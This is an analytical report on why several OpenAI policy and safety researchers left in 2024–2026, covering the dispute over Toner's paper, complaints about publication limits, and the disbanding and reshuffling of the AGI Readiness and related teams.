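A dispute in October 2023 shows most clearly what Altman considered damaging. That month CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner, then an OpenAI director, wrote with colleagues.

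Toner and her co-authors asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Their answer was "costly signals", statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it goes back on its word. They distinguished four kinds:

- "tying hands", in which a government or company makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break
- "sunk costs", which it pays at the start, for instance by building facilities to test AI
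- "installment costs", which it agrees to pay in future, for instance through continuing verification of its systems
- "reducible costs", which it pays at the start but can recover over time, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret

Most of this had little to do with OpenAI. Of the three case studies, one dealt with military AI, one with how governments promote democratic values in AI, and one with how companies release language models. In the last, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Toner and her co-authors criticised the hype ChatGPT had generated and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have set off. They praised Anthropic for initially deciding not to release its own chatbot, Claude. Holding back a finished product is a good example of a costly signal because the company gives up potential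 customers and attention.

According to Futurism, Altman rebuked Toner in an email seen by the New York Times, saying that the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the company over a data breach. The New Yorker's Charles Duhigg, citing a source familiar with the events, wrote that Altman then set board members against each other to force her out. Toner later said that matters came to a head after the paper appeared, according to Fortune (2024), but also that the four directors who dismissed Altman had stopped believing what he told them after years of similar problems, so the paper was at most the last of several causes.

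Altman had reason to worry about one of OpenAI's own directors criticising the company in print while it was under investigation. But the investigation, as Futurism described it, concerned users' personal information, and the paper concerned product releases, so the paper seems unlikely to have done much harm there. Its criticism of ChatGPT and praise for a competitor were more obviously embarrassing.

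Toner wrote the paper as an academic and OpenAI had no right to approve it, so this was not a case of publication review. Altman complained after the paper came out. Newspapers reported the dispute within weeks, and OpenAI's policy researchers could read that a director's paper had angered the chief executive. Some of them may have become more careful as a result. Meyer and Obsolete both linked the dispute to Brundage's departure a year later, although Brundage did not mention it.

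### Kokotajlo's account of a "chilling effect"

Kokotajlo was the first of the departing researchers to publicly criticise OpenAI over limits on publishing research. In August 2024 he told Goldman that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that there was an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings of OpenAI" over what was appropriate to publish. He linked both to his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for what that would involve.

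If he was right, people whose job was to improve OpenAI's image and influence legislation had gained a say over research that legislators might use. Policy research is only useful to outsiders if researchers can reach conclusions that the company's lobbyists dislike. For example, a paper recommending licences for AI developers could make it harder for the lobbyists to oppose a licensing bill.

Kokotajlo did not name a paper that OpenAI had stopped or changed. He had left in April, four months before the interview, so he had no direct experience of the review process after that. OpenAI's general statement to Goldman did not address publishing, so the company neither denied his account nor explained who approved research.

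Brundage's post appeared two months later and partly supports Kokotajlo's account. Brundage was on much better terms with the company and had helped write the rules, but still found them too restrictive. He blamed OpenAI's prominence and the many angles from which it reviewed its work, and did not single out communications or lobbying staff. Both explanations could be true, since a more prominent company has more reason to involve such staff, but only Kokotajlo claimed that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over research.

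Some evidence points the other way. When Rosie Campbell left in November 2024, she told colleagues she was glad that OpenAI had supported neglected and slightly unusual policy work. She had worked on dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents, and digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences. A company that wanted to avoid all awkward subjects would probably not have paid for work on digital sentience, though supporting research is easier than letting researchers publish whatever they find.

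### Tom Cunningham and the economics team

The next complaint came from economists. Tom Cunningham, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, joined OpenAI's Economic Research team and co-wrote a study of how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff profile at METR, the AI testing organisation he later joined. The Economic Research team had been part of Brundage's AGI Readiness group until shortly before Brundage resigned.

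Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. That December, WIRED reported that he had become frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarised the WIRED story. At least one other member of his team had left in recent months.

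According to DigiconAsia, WIRED's unnamed sources went further than the quoted message, saying OpenAI had scaled back studies like its 2023 paper on the occupations most exposed to AI. eWeek's headline is also stronger than Cunningham's words, since a team can feel pressure to act as an advocate without anyone silencing it. Cunningham wrote the message for colleagues and did not make a public case against the company.

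By then the economists reported to Chatterji, and he reported to Lehane, who directed OpenAI's lobbying for federal AI rules that would override state rules. In Brundage's time the company had kept policy research separate from public policy staff. The new arrangement gave authority over the economists to an executive who could more easily persuade legislators if AI looked good for jobs, though it does not prove that he interfered with anyone's findings. The economists' situation resembled what Kokotajlo, who had never belonged to their team, had described more than a year earlier.

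Kwon answered the criticism in an internal memo. He argued that OpenAI should develop solutions to AI's risks as well as identify them, because it played a leading part in putting the technology into the world. That is a sensible ambition for a company with OpenAI's money and influence, but it could be a poor rule for deciding what to publish. If economists found that AI was eliminating entry-level jobs, the public would need to know even if nobody had a solution yet.

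The month after he left, Cunningham wrote *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), his notes from a conference. He complained that hardly anyone had published explicit forecasts of what very capable AI would do to wages, employment and output. Two well-known academic estimates put the gain at 0.06 per cent and 1 per cent a year, but he objected that both effectively assumed AI would get no better. He did not discuss OpenAI's review process in the notes.

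He knew of only two concrete economic forecasts for AGI. In one, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, output triples over 15 years, while wages rise a little and then collapse once machines can do everything. In the other, from the research group Epoch, full automation arrives in 2034, by which time the world economy is ten times as large. Wages rise dramatically at first but collapse at some point after that.

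A company that sells AI could easily hesitate to publish a forecast of collapsing wages under its own name, so Cunningham's research interests help explain why he might have felt constrained at OpenAI. But his notes weaken one argument against the company, because he found that university economists, who do not need OpenAI's permission to publish, had produced very few such forecasts either. The subject may be missing from OpenAI's research partly because it is difficult.

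### Comparing papers before and after October 2024

If OpenAI had begun to hold back inconvenient research, the subjects of its papers might have changed. Economics is the best subject for comparison because the company kept a team working on it after Brundage left.

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published *GPTs are GPTs*, which examined how far language models could affect different kinds of work. Cunningham's reading list includes two later papers, both from 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT*, which he wrote with Chatterji and others, studied what people do with the product. *GDPval* tested how well AI models perform economically valuable real-world tasks.

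The focus of OpenAI's economic papers shifted from the jobs AI might change to how people use ChatGPT and how well AI does its work, which partly fits what WIRED's sources said. But *GDPval* is hard to dismiss as advocacy, because a test showing that AI can do professional work well gives workers and legislators a reason to worry about jobs, even though it may also help OpenAI's sales.

OpenAI's public events emphasise the benefits of AI. In April 2026 OpenAI held a discussion with Chatterji, an OpenAI labour economist and two academics. The host opened by asking where AI was "driving productivity and creating value", and why people could feel some of its effects before they appeared in economic data. One of the academics was Rock, a co-author of the 2023 paper, so OpenAI had not excluded the people who produced its earlier work. The host's introduction is also weak evidence of what OpenAI's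 economists are allowed to publish.

The comparison is less useful for regulation, computing hardware and AI agents. Brundage's team published its main papers on these subjects in 2023 and early 2024, and by the end of November 2024 Brundage, Campbell, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe had all left. OpenAI would probably have published fewer papers of this kind even if it had approved everything its remaining staff wrote.

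A full count of papers would not settle the matter either. Suppose researchers submit ten papers on regulation in one year and reviewers approve eight. The next year, half the researchers have left, the others submit four papers, and reviewers approve all four. The number of published papers has halved, but the approval rate has risen from 80 to 100 per cent. The count would not show whether the reviewers had relaxed or the researchers had learned to submit only safe papers.

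Counting papers also gives equal weight to one that lost its main recommendation in review and one that passed unchanged. And since research takes months to write and approve, a paper from early 2025 may reflect decisions made while Brundage was still at OpenAI. OpenAI could resolve much of this by listing the papers submitted for review, the changes its reviewers requested, and the papers withdrawn by their authors, though the list would still omit papers that researchers were afraid to start.

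### The case for review and the case for leaving

Brundage accepted that companies have good reasons to check research before publication. A paper on dangerous capabilities could teach readers how to misuse a model. OpenAI's staff also see unreleased products and data about users, and the company could not safely give researchers that access if any of them could publish whatever they learned. Without it, researchers could not have done some of their most useful work, including testing models before release.

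Outsiders also tend to treat an employee's paper as the company's position. If OpenAI's researchers tell legislators one thing and its lobbyists tell them another, the legislators will reasonably ask who speaks for the company. OpenAI can limit this confusion with a disclaimer, but it has a legitimate interest in knowing what its staff are about to recommend in its name.

OpenAI's review process also approved uncomfortable work, including the proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation* and the early model's answers in the GPT-4 system card, which is evidence that the company did not always suppress awkward findings. But both were published in 2023, before people had publicly complained about lobbyists' growing influence, so they are little evidence of how OpenAI treated later work.

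Brundage wanted to write about forecasting, regulation, the economy, computing hardware and what he called "AI grand strategy", the question of how humanity as a whole should manage AI. He had already published on all of these topics, partly while at OpenAI, but expected to take a different angle and publish faster after he left. His case for leaving did not depend on OpenAI's reviewers being unreasonable.

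He gave international competition as one example. Obsolete noted that Altman was among the prominent people arguing that democracies must win an AI race against China. Brundage thought this view made companies more likely to neglect safety and raised the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He wanted Western countries to look for ways to cooperate with China instead. A senior adviser to OpenAI would have found it awkward to campaign against its chief executive's view, though Brundage did not claim that the company had stopped him from writing this.

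Independence would also make Brundage's warnings more credible. He had once told members of the effective altruism movement that forecasting AI progress might not be the best use of their time, since many sensible policies did not depend on exact dates. He later changed his mind because he thought most policymakers would act only if they saw the situation as urgent. But people often dismiss an AI company employee's warnings about rapid progress as hype for the company's products.

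Brundage expected to lose some information about the newest systems by leaving OpenAI, although he thought enough was public to justify a sense of urgency. As an example of what outsiders can miss, he said people inside AI companies had realised that a model often performs better if it uses more computing power while answering, and that improvement did not depend only on training. Public analysis of what this meant for policy had only recently begun in earnest. If every policy researcher left the industry, the public might find out about such changes even later.

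Brundage thought that some people inside OpenAI needed to push for good policy positions, but that working outside the company was the better choice more often for policy research than for safety and security. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw in an unreleased model needs access to it, while someone proposing a new regulator mostly needs evidence that others can check and a reputation for independence. Brundage also wanted to campaign for particular measures, such as more money for the US AI Safety Institute and for the office that controls chip exports.

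OpenAI told Meyer that independent research would give Brundage the chance to have an impact "on a wider scale". It offered to support his new venture with funding, early access to models and credits for using them, and assured him that it would not review his work before publication. Even so, a researcher who hopes for another grant may soften his criticism without being asked. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, and planned to make the choice with his future colleagues. They would weigh the research that OpenAI's help would make possible against the damage to their independence, or to the appearance of it.

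## What became of the AGI Readiness team and its work

OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, ending its shared programme of work. It moved the members to other teams and apparently dismissed no one. Brundage, the team's departing leader, broke the news in two sentences of his resignation post, rather than OpenAI announcing it. Obsolete described the news as "buried" in the tweet that announced his departure.

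The economists would work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members would join existing teams. Brundage was handing over some projects to Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher building a new Mission Alignment team. Brundage did not say how many staff were involved, which teams they would join or which projects Achiam would take, and OpenAI does not appear to have published these details since.

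### The team's four functions

Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI. Other members researched frontier policy, meaning the rules and precautions that the most capable models might need. Pamela Mishkin's economists, who had belonged to the team until shortly before, studied AI's effects on the economy.

The team was also working on OpenAI's "levels of AI" framework, which the company had presented to staff in July 2024. The framework describes five stages of AI progress: chatbots, systems that can reason, systems that can act for a user, systems that can invent things, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* credits Brundage's team with developing the stages, but Brundage wrote only that his team had lately been "fleshing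 out" the framework.

He thought the term AGI encouraged people to imagine a single threshold, when companies and governments have to prepare for a series of increasingly capable systems. He hoped he and OpenAI would publish a related paper "before long", but none appears to have come out.

| Function in autumn 2024 | Where OpenAI moved it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to executives and the board | No named successor | Strategic Futures, a team formed in July, works on internal governance; the board has no publicly known adviser on AGI readiness |
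| Frontier policy research | Some projects to Mission Alignment, staff to unnamed teams | Mission Alignment closed early in the year; Strategic Futures covers similar subjects |
| Economic research | Chatterji, the chief economist | Still active in April |
| "Levels of AI" framework | No named successor | No published paper |

Economic research had the clearest future because it kept a senior leader and continued to publish, although Tom Cunningham later complained of pressure to advocate for the company. Frontier policy research is much harder to follow, since an expert on AI agents might have joined the engineers who build them or taken a job unrelated to agents.

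Advice to the board is even harder to trace. Brundage could tell directors about gaps that executives were responsible for closing. After he left, the board still had its safety and security committee, but it did not obviously cover his wider question of whether governments and the public were prepared for AGI.

### Whether Brundage's resignation ended the team

OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly why it closed the team. In a statement to Quartz, it supported Brundage's decision to leave and predicted that he would "continue to raise the bar for the quality of policymaking in industry and government". The statement did not mention his team or who would take over his advisory work.

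Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* says that Brundage's resignation led OpenAI to dissolve the team, which is probably only partly right. He announced both on the same day, and a company can easily break up a team built around one adviser when that adviser leaves.

But OpenAI had begun to rearrange the work before then. The economists had already left the team, and Sam Altman had announced on 25 September, four weeks before Brundage's post, that Achiam would lead Mission Alignment, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI could also have appointed a new head of AGI Readiness, so Brundage's resignation does not fully explain the closure.

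According to The Decoder, Altman's critics thought the closure could mean either that OpenAI no longer expected advanced AI soon or that it was being irresponsible about safety. Altman was still predicting that AGI was close, which counts against the first explanation. The closure alone is weak evidence for the second, because OpenAI may have thought other teams could do the work.

The Decoder also wrote that Brundage had expressed serious concerns about the closure, but he did not criticise it in his post, and he was helping to transfer the projects. His warning that no AI company was ready for AGI was not about the closure.

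### Rosie Campbell's farewell note

Rosie Campbell's departure is the clearest case of the team's dissolution contributing to a resignation. She left in late November 2024, about a month after Brundage. She had spent her first years at OpenAI on safety policies for its API, the developer platform, before she moved to Policy Research and worked closely with Brundage. Some press accounts incorrectly said she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021.

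In her farewell message to colleagues, which she then published on her newsletter, Campbell wrote that the mission of safe and beneficial AGI had always driven her, and that after Brundage's departure and the end of the team, she believed she could pursue it more effectively outside OpenAI. She did not say whether either event alone would have made her leave.

She was grateful to OpenAI for supporting her research on dangerous capabilities, AI agents and digital sentience, but wrote that it broke her heart a little not to see a place for herself to "continue doing this kind of work internally".

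OpenAI had said through Brundage that the remaining staff would have places on other teams, and Campbell had about a month to see what those places offered. She may well have been able to stay at the company, but she did not think she could continue her research there.

Some changes over roughly the past year had also unsettled her, as had the loss of so many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture. She did not identify the changes. She ended with four pieces of advice for the colleagues who stayed:

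- Remember that OpenAI's mission is more than building AGI, because a great deal of work remains to make sure it benefits humanity.
- Consider that OpenAI's present safety methods may fall short once much more capable systems appear, perhaps before the end of the decade.
- Be truthful with one another, including when the truth is awkward or unwelcome.
- Treat the work with the seriousness it deserves, because AI is "not just another tech product".

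Campbell's second point was her most serious warning about safety, but she presented it as a possibility and did not say OpenAI's methods had already failed. Her third point resembles Brundage's warning to staff about groupthink. She accused nobody of dishonesty or carelessness, but she probably would not have chosen this advice if she thought everyone at OpenAI already followed it.

### What the Mission Alignment team did

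Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team took over some of Brundage's projects. Journalists gave conflicting accounts of the team, probably because of its name, since "alignment" in AI research usually means making a model do what people intend. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, described Achiam's team using a job posting for OpenAI's Alignment team, a technical group. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, also wrote that the purpose of Achiam's team was to keep AI models safe and trustworthy.

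Another version of the TechCrunch article, which Ftrain quotes, described a team that communicated OpenAI's mission to the public and the company's employees. Platformer reported that OpenAI had created the team to promote the mission.

In a public discussion that OpenAI published as *Event Replay* (2026), Achiam described his work as head of Mission Alignment as research into how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it to help people, and what new kinds of risk might go beyond present safety frameworks. He had started in technical safety research, but came to think that some safety questions depend on which risks society is willing to accept, so engineers cannot settle them with a better algorithm.

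His interest in new risks overlapped with the work of Brundage's team. When he described the job, he did not mention regulation or computing hardware, the subjects of some of the team's best-known papers. It is unclear which of Brundage's projects he took over and whether he finished them.

The team published little that outsiders can identify as its work. Achiam gave a talk at The Curve, an AI conference, in 2025. He also wrote a paper on AI and international security with Anna Makanju, Jason Pruet and Jonathan Reiber of OpenAI. The paper came out around the time he changed jobs in February 2026, so he probably began it while he led Mission Alignment.

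Achiam and his co-authors argued that uncertainty about AI itself creates strategic risk. For example, a government that expects slow progress and one that expects a sudden leap may misjudge each other's actions. This was substantial policy research, but it concerned competition between states rather than the conduct of AI companies. Mission Alignment may also have given internal advice that never became public, so its few publications do not prove that it did little.

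In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had recently disbanded the team and transferred its seven employees. Panda wrote that OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation" and did not disclose where the employees had gone. The team had lasted about 16 months. Any of Brundage's projects that were still running there had to move again.

### The chief futurist and the Strategic Futures team

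Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist", with a much smaller operation. His one named colleague was Pruet, a physicist who had worked in America's national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam defined the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI. One of his two main subjects was what happens when a model uses more computing power to think for longer. Brundage had complained in 2024 that public analysis of this subject lagged behind what AI companies knew.

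At the February event, Achiam said that he and Pruet hoped to publish something about every two weeks. He also took part in internal discussions about how OpenAI's technology would appear in the world, where he said he would "give my two cents" and argue for the public interest. After October 2024, this is the closest known equivalent to Brundage's advisory work. But Brundage had a defined duty to advise the executives and the board, whereas Achiam described himself as one participant in a conversation.

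Achiam held the new post for less than six months. On 8 July 2026 he announced that he would leave on 24 July. 莊's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*, says that he gave no particular reason and that OpenAI had not said whether anyone would replace him. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) reports that he believed people could now pursue OpenAI's mission from outside a leading AI company. In 2024, Brundage and Campbell had come to similar conclusions about their own work.

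By then OpenAI had a new policy team, Strategic Futures. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, joined on 6 July to lead it. His announcement, *That Untravell'd World* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), lists the team's subjects as catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. Ball would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and work on proposals for legislation and OpenAI's internal governance.

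Strategic Futures covers more of the AGI Readiness team's work than either Mission Alignment or the futurist's office did. Ball, who came from outside the company, did not present it as a successor. He listed executives, lawyers, technical staff and several policy groups among the people the team would work with, but did not include the board.

The team started a blog in August. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argued that concentration of power is the most serious long-term risk from AI. Governments have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which gives ordinary people some bargaining power. If machines could fight, run the bureaucracy and produce the state's revenue, people might lose that power even if they kept the vote.

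Ball wrote that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic structure of society, an awkward principle for a company of OpenAI's size. He also wrote that posts on the blog would generally express their authors' views and not the company's, which is encouraging for researchers who want to publish under their own names. But a company can more easily accept an essay on free society than a paper concluding that its own preparations are inadequate.

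The team also changed the blog's name to avoid confusion with the AI Futures Project, which happens to be Daniel Kokotajlo's organisation.

### Expertise closer to decisions, or the loss of an independent adviser

OpenAI argued for integrating specialists with other teams when it reorganised its safety work in July 2026. The company said safety staff needed a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Free Press Journal. It was not talking about AGI Readiness, but the same argument could justify what it did with that team in 2024.

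The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives arguments for and against a separate safety team. A separate team that arrives late in development may find problems only after engineers have made most of the important decisions, while specialists who sit with the engineers can raise problems earlier. But an independent team can resist the people whose job is to make a model more capable, and it is less clear who can do so once everyone works together.

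Moving to another team could have been an improvement for some members of AGI Readiness. For example, a policy researcher on the team building an AI agent can ask, before launch, that the agent get permission before spending a user's money, while one on a separate policy team might publish that recommendation and wait for someone to adopt it. The economists also gained a chief economist who could speak for their work to senior management.

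The argument is much weaker for Brundage's advice on readiness. Whether OpenAI is ready for more powerful AI depends on its security, safety research and culture, and on the law. A specialist on the security team may know that the company protects its models poorly, and another on the product team that it is about to release a more dangerous one. Someone still has to put the two facts together and advise the executives to wait. OpenAI did not say who would do this after October 2024.

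The old team had limited independence. Brundage was an employee, OpenAI reviewed his publications, and executives could ignore his advice. No public record shows how often they followed it. If they rarely did, OpenAI lost less by closing the team than its critics suppose. But for about 20 months, until Ball arrived, no known team at OpenAI focused mainly on both the company's readiness for AGI and the world's, and Campbell's experience suggests that some of the research had no obvious place elsewhere.

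Two departures in July 2026 also make it doubtful that OpenAI had kept this expertise elsewhere in the company. Sandhini Agarwal, who had written the 2023 paper on AI agents with Brundage, Campbell and others, left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Chloé Bakalar, the company's only dedicated ethicist, also left. Bakalar's work included debates about machine consciousness, a subject close to Campbell's research on digital sentience. OpenAI had not replaced Bakalar by mid-August and said that several teams shared its ethics work.

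That month OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. Ball had said in June that Strategic Futures would work with Preparedness, among other teams, so he now had to find those specialists elsewhere in the company.

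## The stated reasons compared

Kokotajlo, Krueger, Brundage and Campbell each gave a different main reason for leaving OpenAI. Three more policy researchers, Cullen O'Keefe, Richard Ngo and Steven Adler, also left in 2024 but attracted less attention. Their accounts help distinguish the complaints several people shared from those only one person made.

### O'Keefe, Ngo and Adler

O'Keefe, a Harvard-trained lawyer who helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, left OpenAI in April 2024, the same month as Kokotajlo. Gizmodo's *Cullen O'Keefe*, which takes the date from his LinkedIn page, says he had spent more than four years on the governance team. He then joined the Institute for Law & AI, whose profile, *Cullen O'Keefe*, says he held several legal and policy research roles at OpenAI. Zvi's *OpenAI*, a May 2024 blog post on the departures, gives his new position as director of research.

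O'Keefe barely explained his decision. He wrote that he was still pursuing safe and beneficial AGI, "but now in an independent role". He did not criticise OpenAI when he left, though he said separately that he had no obligation to avoid disparaging it.

He may simply have wanted the new job. His publications at the institute are about AI systems that obey the law and how the executive branch should use AI, subjects that suit a legal research centre better than a technology company. But he still owed OpenAI confidentiality, and if he ever acted as its lawyer, he would also have professional duties to it as a former client, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

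Ngo resigned on 13 November 2024, three weeks after Brundage announced his departure. He had worked on AI safety since 2018, first at Google DeepMind and from 2021 as a governance researcher at OpenAI, where Brundage was his boss, according to Transformer.

In his farewell message, reported by Data Center Dynamics, Ngo wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision. He had unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He also cited OpenAI's mission of making AGI and making it go well. He thought the company was on track to make AGI, but he and others had gradually realised how hard it was to contribute reliably to making it go well, especially to preventing risks to humanity's survival.

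Ngo also warned, without saying whom he had in mind, that the scale of what AGI might do can amplify people's biases, rationalisations and tribalism. Kokotajlo had accused OpenAI of rationalising its actions, but Ngo's warning applies equally well to the company's critics. Ngo had enjoyed his time at OpenAI, was not immediately looking for another job, and planned to do mostly independent research on governance and on making AI systems behave as intended.

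Adler also left in mid-November, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*, but said nothing publicly until 27 January 2025. He described his four years at the company in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He joined in December 2020, when OpenAI had about 180 staff, to run its product safety work. He later led the early deployment of GPT-4, then moved to the governance team, where he and Campbell led tests for dangerous capabilities. He finished on the AGI Readiness team under Brundage.

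His January post on X was mostly about the industry. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He wrote that no laboratory knew how to keep AGI aligned with human goals, and that faster competition made it less likely that anyone would find out how in time. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family or retire.

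Adler believed that the companies were stuck in a bad equilibrium, which none of them could improve by acting alone, because even a careful company has to speed up if others cut corners to catch up with it. On the day he posted, share prices fell on news that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Sam Altman said in response that he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. This was much like the reaction Adler had described, although Altman didn't say that OpenAI would test the releases less.

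Adler had seen a smaller version of this pressure in his product safety job. When OpenAI decided whether to let customers use its AI for some purpose without a particular safeguard, it took into account whether another developer already allowed it. If people could already do something with another company's model, letting them do it with OpenAI's seemed to add little harm. Each company can make the same argument, so standards can fall across the industry even if every decision looks reasonable.

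### The seven accounts

Girish Sastry, another policy researcher, is not in the table because he does not appear to have published his reasons for leaving, though he signed later public letters. All seven people in the table still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, so the last column covers only their freedom to criticise the company using public facts.

| Person and role | Left | Explained publicly | Reason, in a few words | Next step | Free to criticise? |
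|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April 2024 | April to August 2024 | "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" | Founded the AI Futures Project | Yes; he refused to sign the exit release |
| Cullen O'Keefe, legal and policy researcher | April 2024 | Only briefly | "now in an independent role" | Institute for Law & AI | Yes, by his own account |
| Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher | Gave notice 14 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | "we need to do more to improve foundational things" | None reported at the time | Yes; the ban never applied to her |
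| Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | 25 October 2024 | 23 October 2024 | "the constraints have become too much" | Planned to start or join a nonprofit | Very probably |
| Richard Ngo, governance researcher | November 2024 | 13 November 2024 | "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world" | Mostly independent research | Very probably |
| Steven Adler, safety researcher on AGI Readiness | Mid-November 2024 | 27 January 2025 | "a very risky gamble" | Independent research and a newsletter | Very probably |
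| Rosie Campbell, policy researcher | Late November 2024 | The week she left | "I can't see a place for me to continue" | A break, with no job chosen | Very probably |

The four were very probably free to criticize OpenAI after they left, because the company decided in May 2024 to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreements. This is an inference, since their own agreements are not public. Brundage was senior enough to have negotiated a mutual non-disparagement agreement, which OpenAI had said it would keep enforcing, but nothing suggests that he did.

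Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler all left OpenAI within about five weeks in the autumn, just as it broke up the AGI Readiness team. Brundage had managed Ngo and Adler and worked closely with Campbell. Only Campbell gave the end of the team as a reason for leaving, but it probably also influenced Adler, who was on the same team and left a few weeks after it was broken up.

### Who gave which reason

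Kokotajlo is the only one of the seven who plainly said that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. Ngo comes closest, but he said he found it harder to trust that his own work would do good, and he blamed this partly on the difficulty of the problem. A researcher could have that doubt even if he fully trusted his company's leaders.

Krueger wanted better decision-making and more accountability, which implies some dissatisfaction with the people in charge. She also said she shared the concerns Jan Leike had published five days earlier. In his statement, which Zvi reprints, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. Krueger, however, did not say that she had lost trust in anyone.

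Leike listed societal impact among the neglected subjects, along with security, monitoring and alignment, so he and Krueger may have agreed about more than the control of future AI. But he mentioned it only briefly, while she named inequality, rights and the environment. None of the other six gave these concerns as reasons for leaving, and the concerns are separate from the worries about AGI.

Brundage shared some of her interest in inequality. He wrote that the best free and paid models had briefly been the same, but that the gap between them would grow as companies sold extra computing power to people who could pay for it. He worried about "a world of cognitive haves and have-nots". He wanted to study this subject after leaving, but did not give it as a reason to leave.

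Only Brundage gave limits on publishing as a reason when he left. Kokotajlo also complained about them, but not until August, four months after he resigned, so they may have mattered less to his decision. O'Keefe and Ngo wanted to work more independently, but neither said that OpenAI had restricted them, and someone can leave a satisfactory job for more independence.

The same reorganisation affected Campbell and Brundage, but they gave different reasons for leaving. Campbell saw no place at OpenAI for the kind of research she did, while Brundage thought he had already done much of what he had set out to do. Ngo doubted how much good he could do there, but he did not say that the company had taken his work away.

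Adler and Kokotajlo both warned about a race between AI companies. Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of racing recklessly, while Adler thought some of its leaders probably wanted to make safer decisions but felt unable to because they had to deal with competitors, investors and suppliers. On Kokotajlo's account, more careful leaders would have made OpenAI considerably safer, but on Adler's, any new leaders would soon have faced the same pressure.

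Adler wanted rules that would let companies be cautious without falling behind their competitors, such as a minimum testing period for each new model. Suppose two companies would both like to test for eight weeks, but each fears that the other will stop after three, so both may stop after three. A rule requiring eight weeks would give both the testing they wanted. It would work only if somebody could check that both were obeying it, and Adler accepted that much about the idea was still unsettled.

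Brundage described almost the same problem when he argued for regulation in his resignation post. He wrote that companies skimp on safety because they assume others will and cannot verify what anyone else is doing. He said he was not commenting specifically on OpenAI. Adler later quoted Brundage's view that people should be able to verify an AI company's practices even if they actively distrust those who run it. On that view, whether Altman deserved Kokotajlo's trust matters much less than whether outsiders can inspect OpenAI.

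### Reasons to doubt a resignation statement

OpenAI's exit terms restricted none of the three people who left in the spring, and probably none of those who left in the autumn, so the terms are probably not the main obstacle to taking these accounts at face value. They had more effect on which other accounts the public could hear.

William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024 and described some of his work on LessWrong, but when people asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment", according to Zvi. By August he and Kokotajlo were writing publicly that they had lost trust in OpenAI, so his silence in the spring was not a sign of contentment. OpenAI had promised in the meantime not to enforce its ban on criticism, which may explain why he waited, though he may also have had other reasons.

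People were also too confident about what such silences meant. When Leike wrote a very short post saying only that he had resigned, some commentators assumed from it that a strict agreement prevented him from saying more. One of them reasoned that, since Leike had not broken the agreement, he could not know of an imminent catastrophe. Leike published his full criticism three days later, so he had apparently only needed some time.

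Confidentiality had a more lasting effect. Campbell mentioned "some of the shifts" of the past year, Ngo the "events of the last twelve months", and Krueger a list of subjects without examples. All three left out the dates, documents and names of decisions that an outsider would want. Honest people who had promised to keep secrets would write this vaguely, but so would people with a weak complaint, and the vagueness therefore does not support their claims.

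Former employees who still own OpenAI equity benefit if the company does well, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Any criticism they do make is therefore more convincing than the same criticism from someone with no financial stake. The incentive is weaker for a farewell note, which is unlikely to change the value of a company as large as OpenAI, than for a lawsuit, which could.

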